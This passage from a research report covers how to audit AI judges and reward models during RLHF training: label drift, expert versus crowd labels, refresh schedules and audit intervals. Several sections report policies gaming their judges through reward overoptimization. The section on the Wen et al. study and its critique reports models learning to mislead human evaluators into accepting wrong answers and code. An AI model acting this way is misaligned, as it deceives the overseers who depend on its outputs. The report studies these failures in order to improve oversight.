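The priority is a weight the developer assigns to each person, and ρ controls how much extra value goes to people with low scores. With ρ = 1, everyone's improvement counts equally. With ρ = −5, the same reduction in error is worth about twice as much for someone with a score of 0.75 as for someone with 0.90. The method estimates the error by comparing the AI labeller's predictions with those of three other models.

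In tests on four collections of synthetic preferences, adding human labels for the 20% of comparisons that the method selected raised the average score from about 82% to 90% when everyone counted equally. Selecting comparisons at random raised it to about 85%, and the best competing method raised it to about 87%. The "human" labels came from the datasets, and the method selected all the comparisons in one batch before seeing any of those labels.

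Ding and colleagues also trained policies on the resulting data with DPO, doubling the priority of a designated group and setting ρ to −5. These policies achieved 75% to 86% of the improvement in predicting preferences that human labels for every comparison would have brought, compared with 40% to 49% when people labelled the comparisons where the AI labeller was least certain. In absolute terms, their method led the best competing one by only 0.3 to 0.5 points. Adjusting the priorities and ρ changed the results by at most 0.13 points in the two collections where they tried it. Finding the wrong AI labels therefore mattered more to the trained policy than deciding whose labels to correct first.

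Thirteen people also ranked responses from four policies in 96 selected cases, without knowing which policy wrote each one. The average rank was 2.30 for the policy trained with this method, 2.31 for one trained on labels for every comparison, and 2.75 for random choice. The raters judged whether a response suited a written profile of another person. This is easier to arrange than asking the people whose preferences are at stake, but it doesn't show whether those people would be satisfied.

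## What if the human labels are wrong or drift?

Human labels can be wrong because labellers disagree at random, because their standard shifts between audits, or because most of them make the same mistake. Collecting more labels averages out random disagreement, but in the other two cases it only narrows the margin of error around a wrong figure. Most of the evidence on this comes from real human labellers, although few of them were auditing a judge during training.

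### Random disagreement

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an OpenAI project, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) hired people to compare summaries of Reddit posts. Pairs of labellers agreed on 72% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other about as often, on 73% of one subset.

Suppose each comparison has a majority opinion, and each labeller independently departs from it with the same probability. If two labellers agree 72% of the time, each departs from the majority about 17% of the time. If a judge's agreement with the majority then falls from 90% to 80%, its agreement with single labellers falls from about 77% to 70%. Detecting this fall takes about 700 labels at each audit, compared with 200 if labellers never departed from the majority.

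Asking one random person about each output gives an unbiased estimate of the average verdict. The sample sizes given earlier for the mean-residual test already account for disagreement between labelers. Labeling a new output usually helps more than getting a second opinion on an old one, because it also reduces the sampling error from auditing only some of the outputs. Second opinions are worth getting when a single label matters, for example before penalizing a supposed exploit. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority of three labels, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%.

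### When the standard moves

In the same project, Stiennon and colleagues used a simple check for labeller drift, a gradual change in the criteria people use. Most batches included comparisons between summaries from their original supervised model and reference summaries written by people. Neither source changed, so a change in how often labellers preferred one to the other would have suggested that their criteria had shifted. The rate stayed roughly constant, within noise. The check works like an anchor set, except that it tests the labellers instead of the judge.

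A steady rate is stronger evidence against drift when each batch has more control pairs. With 100 pairs per batch and preferences near 50%, chance alone can move the rate by up to 14 points between two batches. Reliably detecting a 10-point drift takes about 390 pairs per batch.

The control can also miss a shift that affects only new kinds of output. If labellers become stricter about unsupported claims and the control summaries contain none, the control rate won't change. A more direct check is to have today's labellers relabel a random sample of the last audit without seeing the old labels. In the earlier win-rate example, the judge's overstatement grew from 7 points to 18. Suppose today's labellers put it at 12 points on the old outputs. By their standard, the judge's error has grown by only 6 points, and the other 5 points of the increase come from the change in labelling.

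Drift can also make human labels more accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check facts in 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. The raters' accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first wave to 82.7% in the third, when the same pool had more practice. An AI rater scored 87.7% on the same sentences. If its mistakes were unrelated to the human raters' mistakes, its agreement with a typical human rater would have risen from 69% to 75% without any change in the AI.

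Replacing the labellers can move the standard much further. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses using the same rubric. Their ratings were barely consistent (intraclass correlations of 0.09 to 0.30), and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. The differences were systematic, with gaps between raters of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Interviews showed that these differences came from different clinical approaches, such as putting safety first or keeping the user engaged. If one of these psychiatrists did the first audit and another did the second, a judge could appear to lose more than a point without having changed.

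Keeping the same mix of labellers makes audits comparable, but somebody still has to decide whose standard the model should meet.

Some labels may not reflect a settled opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot responses, received ratings across the whole scale. It suggests asking for repeat ratings to find unstable items. Labellers should rate the item again without seeing their first rating, rather than being asked to confirm it, because people are bad at noticing that a choice isn't theirs. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's preferences between texts, and the participants missed 91% of the swaps.

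### Letting human disagreement set the threshold

A judge shouldn't fail an audit just because the week's outputs were hard for everyone. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe a weekly review at Netflix that allows for this. Their AI judge screens short explanations of why the service recommends a title. No policy was training against it, but the procedure would work during training too:

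1. Each week, draw about 300 explanations from those the judge passed immediately, passed after revision or rejected, with extra weight on new titles.
2. Have at least three people label each explanation, and take the majority label as the reference.
3. Compare the judge and each individual rater with the majority labels, for example on the share of bad explanations they reject.
4. Raise an alert if the judge scores more than two standard deviations below the average rater.

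If three raters reject 94%, 90% and 86% of the bad explanations, their average is 90% and the standard deviation is 4 points, so the judge must reject at least 82%. In a harder week, with raters at 90%, 82% and 74%, the threshold falls to 66%.

The rule is unreliable with only three raters because chance can make the standard deviation anything from a sixth to nearly twice its true value. Each rater's vote also counts toward the majority, so three raters flipping coins would each match it 75% of the time, while an outside judge would match it only 50% of the time. This makes the test harder for the judge, but greater disagreement among raters makes it easier. Passing means that the judge did about as well as a person, so a judge can pass while doing badly if people are also doing badly.

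The judge stayed within the limit throughout a five-week trial, so the alert has not been tested on a real failure. Reviewers learned more by reading the explanations, where they noticed, for instance, comparisons between stand-up specials that shared descriptive tags but came from very different cultural contexts. When such a pattern recurs, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines for both the raters and the judge. This deliberately changes the standard, so a developer who does the same should relabel part of the old sample before comparing audits.

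### Independent labels and a second reviewer

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a system at Meta for assessing chatbots that serve businesses' customers. A person and an AI judge label each sampled conversation independently. If they agree, their label is final. Otherwise, a second reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning, then decides. Top annotators audit a sample of these decisions, and a smaller group of experts can overrule them.

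In about 82% of conversations with each of two chatbots, the combined process correctly determined whether the chatbot had completed its task. The judge alone was right in 76% of conversations with the first chatbot and 75% with the second, and people alone were right in 68% and 75%. Luo and Gao give no confidence intervals, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

The audits also showed that, after more than a year in use, the judge had a Youden's J of −0.022 for detecting failures that the chatbot could have avoided, which is no better than guessing, even though measures of its individual components had looked acceptable. After repeated revisions, J reached 0.55.

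The weak point is showing the second reviewer the judge's reasoning, which may sway their decision. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how AI suggestions affect labels by having 410 crowdworkers tag themes in excerpts from community conversations. GPT-4's tags had an F1 score of 0.47 against the majority labels of people working alone, and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. (F1 combines missed tags and false ones, and 1 is perfect.) An experienced reviewer settling a dispute may be harder to sway than crowdworkers labelling from scratch.

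Jain and colleagues found that showing people evidence without the AI's reasoning or verdict was a safer way to help them. On the 280 sentences where the AI rater was least confident, people working alone were right 69.3% of the time. Showing them only search results and quoted evidence raised this to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict brought no significant gain over working alone, because people did better when the AI was right but worse when it was wrong.

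A second reviewer should examine the evidence and record a verdict before reading the judge's reasoning. The developer can measure how much the reasoning influences reviewers by hiding it in a random share of disputes. Suppose reviewers side with the judge in 60% of disputes when they see its reasoning and in 45% when they don't. If people and the judge disagree on 20% of outputs, showing the reasoning raises the judge's measured agreement by 0.20 × 15, or 3 percentage points.

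The first person and the judge can agree and both be wrong, just as two AI judges can, so the second reviewer should also check some of the cases on which they agree. If the person and the judge agree on 80% of outputs and the reviewer overturns 5 of 100 such cases, both are wrong on about 4% of all outputs.

Perfect agreement between people is also a reason for caution. Late in the Meta project, the reviewers' labels began to match the audit labels every time. Luo and Gao treat the reviewers' accuracy from then on as unmeasurable rather than perfect.

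### When outputs persuade people as well as the judge

A policy that learns to fool the judge may also learn to fool the people auditing it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to check each answer about a long passage. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to check each program and could run their own tests. Both groups assessed responses from 7-billion-parameter models before and after training, using 250 questions per task, without knowing which version had written each response.

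For the question task, the training reward came from either a general reward model or one trained on similar questions. For the programming task, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, which stood in for the simple tests people tend to write. Longer answer keys and full test suites determined which responses were actually correct.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | People's error rate | Wrong responses that people accepted |
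|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments. The evaluators didn't put in less effort, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). Those programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

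The study's explanation for the effect has not held up well. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, attribute much of the effect to major bugs. In the question task, the training code cut the passages so short that the policy usually lacked the information needed to answer, and the reward model was not given the passage at all. When they corrected the experiment that used the general reward model, correctness rose along with the reward. They did not repeat the human evaluations or correct the other two experiments.

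The original study is therefore poor evidence that ordinary training misleads people. It is better evidence of what can happen when a policy trains against a judge that can't check its answers, which is a realistic worry with AI judges. Similarly, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after training on feedback, over 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, but in a shopping benchmark the model also made more unverified claims and used more vague or misleading language. The experiment did not measure how often this language led people to wrong conclusions.

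A re-audit can miss growth in a judge's overstatement when human labelers share the judge's errors. Suppose half of a policy's programs are wrong throughout training, and both the judge and the labelers accept all the correct ones. Before training, the judge accepts 60% of the wrong programs and the labelers accept 30%. Their overall pass rates are 80% and 65%, so the audit finds a 15-point overstatement. Training then raises their acceptance rates for wrong programs to 78% and 48%. Their overall pass rates become 89% and 74%, and the re-audit finds the same 15 points. But only 50% of the programs are correct, so the judge's true overstatement has grown from 30 points to 39.

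Mixing in outputs with known errors can reveal wrong or drifting human labels, as long as those errors resemble the ones the policy makes now. Otherwise, the developer is testing reviewers on outdated outputs, which is the same mistake as testing an AI judge on them. The Meta system hides test items with known answers in reviewers' normal work, and results from regular testing led to more than 70 reviewer reassignments.

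### What labellers believe about the model

People's preferences also depend on how capable they think the model is. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car, one with faster driving and one with more cautious driving, and asked them to choose between the two. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither.

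People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (46 people per group, p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no introductory video. The analysis used only answers people gave with extremely high confidence. Nobody in this study labelled text, but telling labellers that a new checkpoint is much better could plausibly change their standard in the same way.

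Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labellers representative examples of the current policy's behavior, so that their preferences suit what it can do. That makes sense for collecting training data, but in an audit it could change the labellers' standard from one checkpoint to the next. Auditors should instead keep the instructions the same, mix outputs from old and new checkpoints, and hide which checkpoint each output came from.

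### When fewer, better labels are worth it

A re-audit measures how well the judge agrees with particular labellers working under particular instructions, time limits and tools. The developer should record these conditions with the result, since changing any of them can change the measured agreement. If the developer wants to know whether the outputs are correct, better labels may be worth paying for, even if that means buying fewer.

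Suppose $1,000 buys either 1,000 ordinary labels or 100 expert ones, which fits the price range that Lambert gives. With the earlier standard deviation of 0.47, the standard errors are 1.5 and 4.7 points. If the experts have no shared bias, their labels give the lower expected squared error once the ordinary labellers' bias exceeds

√(0.47²/100 − 0.47²/1,000) = 0.045

or 4.5 points. With $10,000, the threshold falls to 1.4 points. In the programming example above, people overstated the pass rate by 24 points after training, so experts or a full test suite would be well worth the cost.

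The developer can also have experts label a random part of the ordinary sample, then use prediction-powered inference to correct the average of the ordinary labels.

Experts are most useful where there is a correct answer that other people miss. On questions of judgment, as with the three psychiatrists, hiring an expert may only mean adopting that expert's standard.

Tools can be a cheaper way to get better labels, but they need regular testing. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, using the AI's verdict where it was confident and a majority vote of people elsewhere gave 89.3% accuracy. Giving those people search results and quoted evidence raised it to 91.3%. By the third wave, the more practised raters no longer benefited from the evidence, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were working alone.

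## What have more frequent rounds of fresh labels gained?

Judges retrained on fresh labels have produced policies that people prefer, but no experiment with human labellers shows how often to retrain them. Anthropic and Meta both worked in roughly weekly rounds without testing another interval. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found that most methods gained little after the third round, though its labels came from a gold judge instead of people.

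Nearly all of this evidence concerns refreshes, in which researchers retrained the judge on the new labels. No study varied how often people checked a judge that was kept fixed.

### Retraining the judge during a run

Ziegler and colleagues tested frequent rounds of fresh human labels in 2019. They trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model to continue a passage in a particular style (cheerful or vividly descriptive) and to summarize Reddit posts or news articles. In the offline version, people labelled only the starting policy's outputs, and the reward model stayed the same throughout. In the online version, people kept labelling outputs from the current policy, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during the run on all the labels collected so far.

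They collected most of the labels early. Before the policy produced its nth response out of N, they required

labels so far = initial labels + (total − initial labels) × (1 − (1 − n/N)²)

and they paused training if the labellers fell behind. N was 2 million, so three-quarters of the later labels were due by the halfway point. They spaced the retrainings evenly by label count, which put the first one after roughly 50,000 responses, or 100 batches of summaries. Towards the end, a single reward model scored about 450,000 responses, or nearly 900 batches.

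With 60,000 labels for each version, a majority of three labellers preferred the online policy's summary for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit posts.) With 5,000 labels for each style task, the online policy won 50% of comparisons for cheerful text and 52% for descriptive text, so the refreshes made no clear difference. On these tasks, policies trained on 5,000 labels did about as well as ones trained on 20,000, which suggests that the reward model had already learned the standard from the starting policy's outputs.

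The summarization result is less certain than it looks, because training runs varied a lot and the researchers could not afford to repeat them with human labels. In the same evaluation, labellers preferred the online Reddit policy trained on 30,000 labels to the one trained on 60,000 in 60% of cases. Extra labels should not make a policy worse, so chance can apparently move a result 10 points away from an even split. Online training's wins on the two datasets were 14 and 15 points above an even split, and the agreement between them makes the result somewhat more credible.

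The rapid schedule also made it harder to control label quality. By the time the labelling company identified a careless worker, the reward model had often already trained on some of that person's labels. The final policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles, yet labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of cases, respectively. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers were checking for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy. If so, the frequent refreshes fitted the reward model to that shortcut.

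They decided to work in batches from then on. They would collect labels, train the reward model, train the policy with that reward model frozen, and only then collect more labels. This leaves time to check each batch before training on it.

### Weekly rounds

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic updated its reward models and policies roughly once a week. Crowdworkers chatted with the latest policies and picked the better of two responses at each turn. Anthropic trained a new policy each round instead of continuing to train the previous one. The crowdworkers saw several versions at once, partly because reinforcement learning tends to make a single policy's outputs less varied.

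The researchers ran one controlled test of whether the fresh labels helped. They trained one reward model on 44,000 comparisons collected at the start of the project, and another on the same number drawn equally from the start, an intermediate stage and the weekly rounds. They then trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each reward model with identical settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture.

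This is good evidence that fresh labels improve training more than additional old ones, at least for helpfulness, the only quality tested. It isn't evidence about how often to collect fresh labels, because both policies trained against a fixed reward model. The project ran weekly rounds, and nobody compared them with daily or monthly ones.

Meta also collected preferences in weekly batches for its Llama 2 chat models, gathering more than 1.4 million comparisons over five versions of the policy, and did not test another interval either. Both companies may have chosen a week for practical reasons, since labelling contractors often deliver weekly. Repeated rounds are still normal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes production training as an ongoing process of updating preference data and reward models, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls the approach effective but expensive and time-consuming.

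Bai and colleagues also report that their final reward model, trained on data from every stage, agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of held-out comparisons from the start of the project, 70% from the intermediate stage and 67% from the weekly rounds. They attribute the fall to the responses having improved, which made the better one harder to pick out. An auditor could easily mistake such a fall for a sign that the judge is out of date. A developer can check by testing the old judge and a refreshed one on the same new comparisons. If both score 67%, the age of the old judge did not cause the fall.

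They also estimated how long one reward model stays reliable during training. They split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. The two models' scores for the policy stayed close until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training scored the policy increasingly higher than the other did. Two reward models trained on similar data probably share many errors, so a check by people might have found a problem sooner.

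### What a scaling law predicts for more rounds

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a formula for how a policy's true quality changes as it trains against a fixed judge:

gold score = d × (α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and the logarithm is natural. The coefficient α reflects how fast training improves the outputs, and β reflects how fast the judge's errors undo that improvement. A 6-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold judge in place of people, and the judges used in training had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Larger judges had a smaller β, while α stayed about the same.

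The gold score peaks where log d = α/β − 1. Substituting this into the formula gives a peak score of βd, a convenient unit for what follows.

Gao and colleagues then asked what would happen if people supplied fresh labels partway through. Suppose k rounds each use a new judge and each cover a distance of d/k. If α and β are the same in every round and the distances add up, the total is

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d × (α − β log d) + βd log k

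The first term on the right is the score from a single round of the same total length, so the extra rounds add βd log k. The table shows the result when d is the distance at which a single round's score would peak.

| Rounds | Gold score, with one round = 1 | Added by the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | |
| 2 | 1.69 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 2.39 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 3.08 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 3.77 | 0.06 |

Going from 1 round to 4 adds 1.39, and so does going from 4 to 16, because log 16 − log 4 = log 4. But the second increase requires 12 extra rounds, compared with 3 for the first.

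In these experiments, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. A run that ends at 100 nats reaches a d of 10, so each of four equal rounds covers 2.5, and fresh labels would be due at about 6, 25 and 56 nats.

The prediction has to fail when k is large. According to the formula, a developer could reach any score over the same distance by adding rounds, but training on any other judge cannot raise the score more over that distance than training directly on the gold judge would. The formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0. Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds near there, and very short rounds stay in that region. They expect a minimum useful distance per round but did not measure it, and they did not train any policy for more than one round.

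Keeping β constant also requires enough labels for each new judge. In their experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. If that threshold applied elsewhere, a budget of 20,000 labels would support at most ten rounds, unless each judge also trained on labels from earlier rounds.

Extra rounds also do not reduce the error caused by noise in a judge's scores. Even on familiar outputs, this noise makes training favor responses that scored well by chance as well as good ones. Gao and colleagues assign this loss to α, which more rounds do not change.

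### How many rounds are worth their cost

The law leads to a simple rule for the number of rounds. Suppose each round costs c, expressed in the units of the gold score. To set c, the developer has to decide how large an improvement would justify the money and delay of one more round. The gain minus the cost is then

βd log k − ck

A small increase in k raises the first term at a rate of βd/k and the cost at a rate of c. The best number of rounds is where the two are equal:

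k = βd/c

At the single-round peak, the first round's total gain is βd. If another round costs a tenth of what that gain is worth, the developer should plan for ten rounds. If it costs more than the whole gain is worth, one round is best. A better judge has a smaller β, so it needs fewer refreshes to move the policy the same distance. Moving the policy further takes more refreshes.

Choosing the wrong k reduces the net benefit fairly little. In the example, ten rounds give a score of 1 + log 10, or 3.30, and subtracting 1.00 for the rounds leaves a net benefit of 2.30. The net benefit is 2.11 with five rounds and 2.00 with twenty, so halving the best number reduces it less than doubling does. This is useful to know because β is hard to estimate before a run.

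This calculation assumes that every round starts from a sound policy, but when researchers tried repeated rounds, one bad round spoiled the later ones.

### Four rounds with a gold judge

Wolf and colleagues ran the kind of multi-round experiment that Gao and colleagues had left for later work. The policy had 410 million parameters, the judges were reward models with 70 or 160 million, and the gold judge was a reward model with 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and the gold judge picked the better answer to each. The researchers trained a new reward model on these preferences, then trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly every setup with eight random seeds.

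After the first round, policies that had moved more than about 200 nats from the starting point were badly overoptimized, with gold scores below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model each time kept positive gold scores at that distance. The gap between the judge's scores and the gold judge's shrank with each round, but the improvements also got smaller, and most methods gained little after the third round. Some overoptimization remained in every setup.

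Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of using the labels:

- training each reward model only on the newest 1,000 preferences
- drawing the same number from all the rounds so far
- pooling every preference collected so far

Pooling gave the best policies, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Part of its advantage must come from having more labels, since the pool held 4,000 preferences by the fourth round. The study has no comparison with a reward model trained on 4,000 preferences on the starting policy's outputs, so it can't separate the value of more labels from the value of keeping old ones.

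The other two methods give cleaner evidence that fresh labels help. Their reward models learned from no more preferences in the fourth round than in the first, yet the resulting policies were much better. This agrees with Bai and colleagues' controlled test, which used human labelers. Combining the reward models by averaging their scores or their weights brought no clear gain over using only the newest one. With the larger judges, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked almost as well as pooling the labels.

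The flattening after three rounds may not generalize. Rounds stop helping once the judge is stable, meaning that retraining it on the outputs of a policy trained against it would produce the same judge. Repeated retraining provably reaches such a point quickly under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the judge causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. Wolf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition, because a slightly different reward can lead to a very different policy.

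Each extra round in the experiment also added 6,000 training steps, and in the best setup those steps began again from the original model. The experiment therefore doesn't directly show the effect of dividing a run of fixed length into two, four or eight parts, which is what a scheduler would need to know and what the βd log k formula describes.

### Why a late audit may not save the policy

The policy each round started from mattered as much as the labels. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable choice. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The reward models in these runs still learned from fresh labels in every round, and the same way of drawing labels worked well when the policy restarted. Long training had made the damaged policy's outputs less varied, which would leave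 a better judge with few good responses to reward.

Wolf and colleagues also tried a compromise, beginning each round from a weighted average of the last round's starting and final policies. This improved the gold score steadily on average, but the seeds with the worst overoptimization did not recover. It worked better with the larger judges, possibly because those judges caused less damage in the first place.

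A re-audit after severe overoptimization may therefore identify the problem correctly but still leave the developer without a policy worth continuing. The first audit of a run is especially important for this reason, and it should happen before the policy passes its peak. In the four-round schedule derived from Gao and colleagues' law, fresh labels are due after only 6 of the 100 nats. Ziegler and colleagues also collected most of their labels early.

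Saved checkpoints are the best protection against a late audit. A developer who can return to a version from before the damage loses only the training done after that version. Restarting from the original model is safer but loses all progress. Wolf and colleagues did not test returning to the last checkpoint that had passed an audit, which would usually lose less training than a full restart.

Their policy was small and moved hundreds of nats from its starting point under a very weak KL penalty. Larger policies that stay closer to where they started may recover more easily, but a developer would be unwise to rely on that.

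### New labels after every 64 comparisons

*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, from Google DeepMind, reports the largest gain from frequent updating. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison between two responses for each prompt. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro made the choices in place of people. They compared four methods:

| Method | How often the judge and policy change | Which responses get compared |
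|---|---|---|
| Offline | once, after all the labels | two from the starting policy |
| Periodic | every 25,600 comparisons | two from the latest policy |
| Online | every 64 comparisons | a random two of 16 from the current policy |
| Online with guided choice | every 64 comparisons | the two of 16 whose comparison is most uncertain |

For guided choice, the reward model had an ensemble of 100 small networks, each predicting which response would win. The method selected the pair of responses on which the networks' predictions varied most.

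With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched what offline training achieved with 200,000. That tenfold reduction is the effect of the whole method, not of frequent updates alone. The other two methods also clearly beat offline training, so some of the gain came from using current outputs. The researchers also note that periodic training improves as the period shrinks, but they show the four methods' win rates only as curves and don't report how much frequency alone reduces the number of comparisons needed.

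Even the step from periodic to online training changed several things at once. The periodic method trained a new reward model and policy from scratch every 25,600 comparisons, while the online method kept updating the same two models. The online policy also learned from the highest- and lowest-scoring of its 16 responses to a prompt, which gives a stronger signal than two random responses.

The ablations show that frequent updates were not enough by themselves. In the basic version of online training, the policy's win rate eventually collapsed. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier checkpoint avoided the collapse but gave a worse policy. The researchers solved this by adding a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to the training signal. That signal is normally the reward model's estimate of the chance that one response beats another, minus one half.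 Updating the policy directly from the comparisons, without a reward model, did somewhat better than offline training but far worse than the full online method.

The same Gemini-based model supplied the training labels and scored the final policies, so a policy that had learned to exploit the model's errors would have looked successful. The study therefore measures how efficiently a policy can learn to score well with a particular labeller. The projected thousandfold saving at one million labels comes from extrapolating the curves well beyond the range tested.

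The schedule would also be slow with human labellers. Twenty thousand comparisons in batches of 64 make about 312 rounds. If each batch took an hour to come back, the waiting would add up to 13 days. If each took a day, it would add up to more than ten months. The periodic method would need only eight rounds for all 200,000 comparisons, so it is the more realistic model for human labelling.

### A case where refreshing did not help

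Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) provide a counterexample in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. They trained language models to predict their own behavior, such as how likely an edit to a prompt is to change their answer. The correct label comes from running the model on both versions of the prompt. Training changes the model, so labels made with the original model can become wrong, and the researchers tested whether redoing some of them during training helped.

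In supervised fine-tuning experiments on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, researchers redid 100 or 1,000 labels every 30, 62 or 125 steps. They measured success by ROC AUC, the chance that the model gives a random edit that changes its answer a higher probability of doing so than a random edit that doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5. With the best training format, the score was 0.731 without refreshes and between 0.718 and 0.725 with them. These differences are close to the variation between seeds, but the refreshes added 25% to 60% to the training time. With a simpler format that contained only the labels, two refresh schedules did better than none and four did worse.

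In reinforcement learning, Zeng and colleagues refreshed the labels every 6, 12 or 23 steps, and every schedule did worse than not refreshing them. The score was 0.700 without refreshes, 0.577 to 0.665 when they redid 100 labels each time, and 0.506 to 0.538 when they redid 500. They explain that the model's behavior had changed too little after about 250 steps of fine-tuning for new labels to differ much from the old ones. That accounts for the lack of benefit, but not for why refreshing more labels did more harm in reinforcement learning.

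The study is only loosely comparable to training with an AI judge. No judge gave the rewards, so the policy had no judge to exploit, and such exploitation is the main reason to refresh a judge. The labels recorded the model's own behavior and could become false as the model changed, whereas a human preference between two old responses stays valid after the policy changes. The training also changed the model only slightly. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that new labels always help. When little has changed, a refresh takes time and may replace a steady training signal with a noisier one.

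### What an audit could gain without a refresh

If the judge stays the same, a re-audit can improve a run only by telling the developer when to stop or go back. Gao and colleagues' law gives an idea of what that is worth. If training continues to m times the distance at which the gold score peaks, the fraction of the peak score that remains is

m × (1 − log m)

The policy keeps 97% of its best score at 1.25 times the peak distance, 89% at 1.5 times, 61% at twice, and none at about 2.7 times. KL divergence is the square of this distance, so these points correspond to 1.6, 2.25, 4 and 7.4 times the KL at the peak.

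A developer who audits each time d has grown by a quarter, and stops at the first audit after the peak, would therefore lose at most 3%. This assumes the audit can detect the decline, which is unlikely so soon because a 3% fall is hard to see with a few hundred human labels. However, missing a fall that small does little harm. When d reaches twice its value at the peak, the loss is 39%, which even a modest audit might detect.

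The law implies that refreshing helps much more than stopping on time. Perfect audits of a fixed judge can preserve the peak score of 1 in the table of rounds, while three refreshes would raise the score to 2.39 over the same distance. That 2.39 is an untested prediction, and Wolf and colleagues' results support only its general direction.

Developers can use the same labels for testing and retraining. Throughout their online runs, Ziegler and colleagues had people compare the current policy's outputs with the starting policy's, which showed how often the current policy won. They then added these comparisons to the reward model's training data. As with any labels used for a refresh, the testing has to happen before the model trains on them.

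## Should audits run on a fixed interval, a trigger or a cost rule?

Audits should run at fixed intervals, measured by how much the policy has changed, and triggers should be able to add audits but never cancel one. A cost rule is the best way to set the interval. Triggers have outperformed fixed schedules in several experiments, but none of those experiments used delayed human labels on the outputs of a policy in training.

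### The square-root rule

Suppose an audit, with any repair it leads to, leaves the judge accurate, and the harm from its errors then grows steadily. After t steps, each step of training does s × t of harm. Over an interval of T steps this adds up to sT²/2. If the audit and repair cost A, the average cost per step is

A/T + sT/2

Short intervals make the first term large, and long ones make the second term large. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

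T = √(2A/s)

Harm and audit cost must be in the same unit, and one way to put harm in dollars is to measure wasted computing. If a step costs $100 and a fifth of its effect is wasted 100 steps after an audit, the harm has reached $20 per step, so s, the rate at which harm grows, is 0.2. If an audit costs $1,000 (A), the best interval is √(2 × 1,000/0.2), or 100 steps, and the average cost is $20 per step. If the judge's accuracy decays four times as fast, s is 0.8 and the best interval halves to 50 steps.

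A developer will rarely know s well, but the rule tolerates rough estimates. In the example, an estimate of s that is wrong by a factor of four would lead to audits every 50 or every 200 steps, which would cost $25 per step instead of $20, only 25% more.

The rule also covers sudden failures. Suppose the policy has a 1-in-500 chance at each step of finding an exploit, which then does $100 of harm per step until the next audit. At t steps after an audit, the expected harm per step is about t/500 × $100, so s is again 0.2 and the best interval is again 100 steps. This works as long as a failure within any one interval is fairly unlikely.

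Some judges barely decay. The judge that Agnihotri and Kapoor tested never gave the policy too high an average score during 100 steps of training, so s was close to zero and frequent audits would have been wasted.

### Counting distance instead of steps

The interval between audits should be based on how far the policy has moved, because the judge's errors depend on how much the policy's outputs have changed. A convenient measure is the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the one people last audited. In the experiments behind the overoptimization law, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

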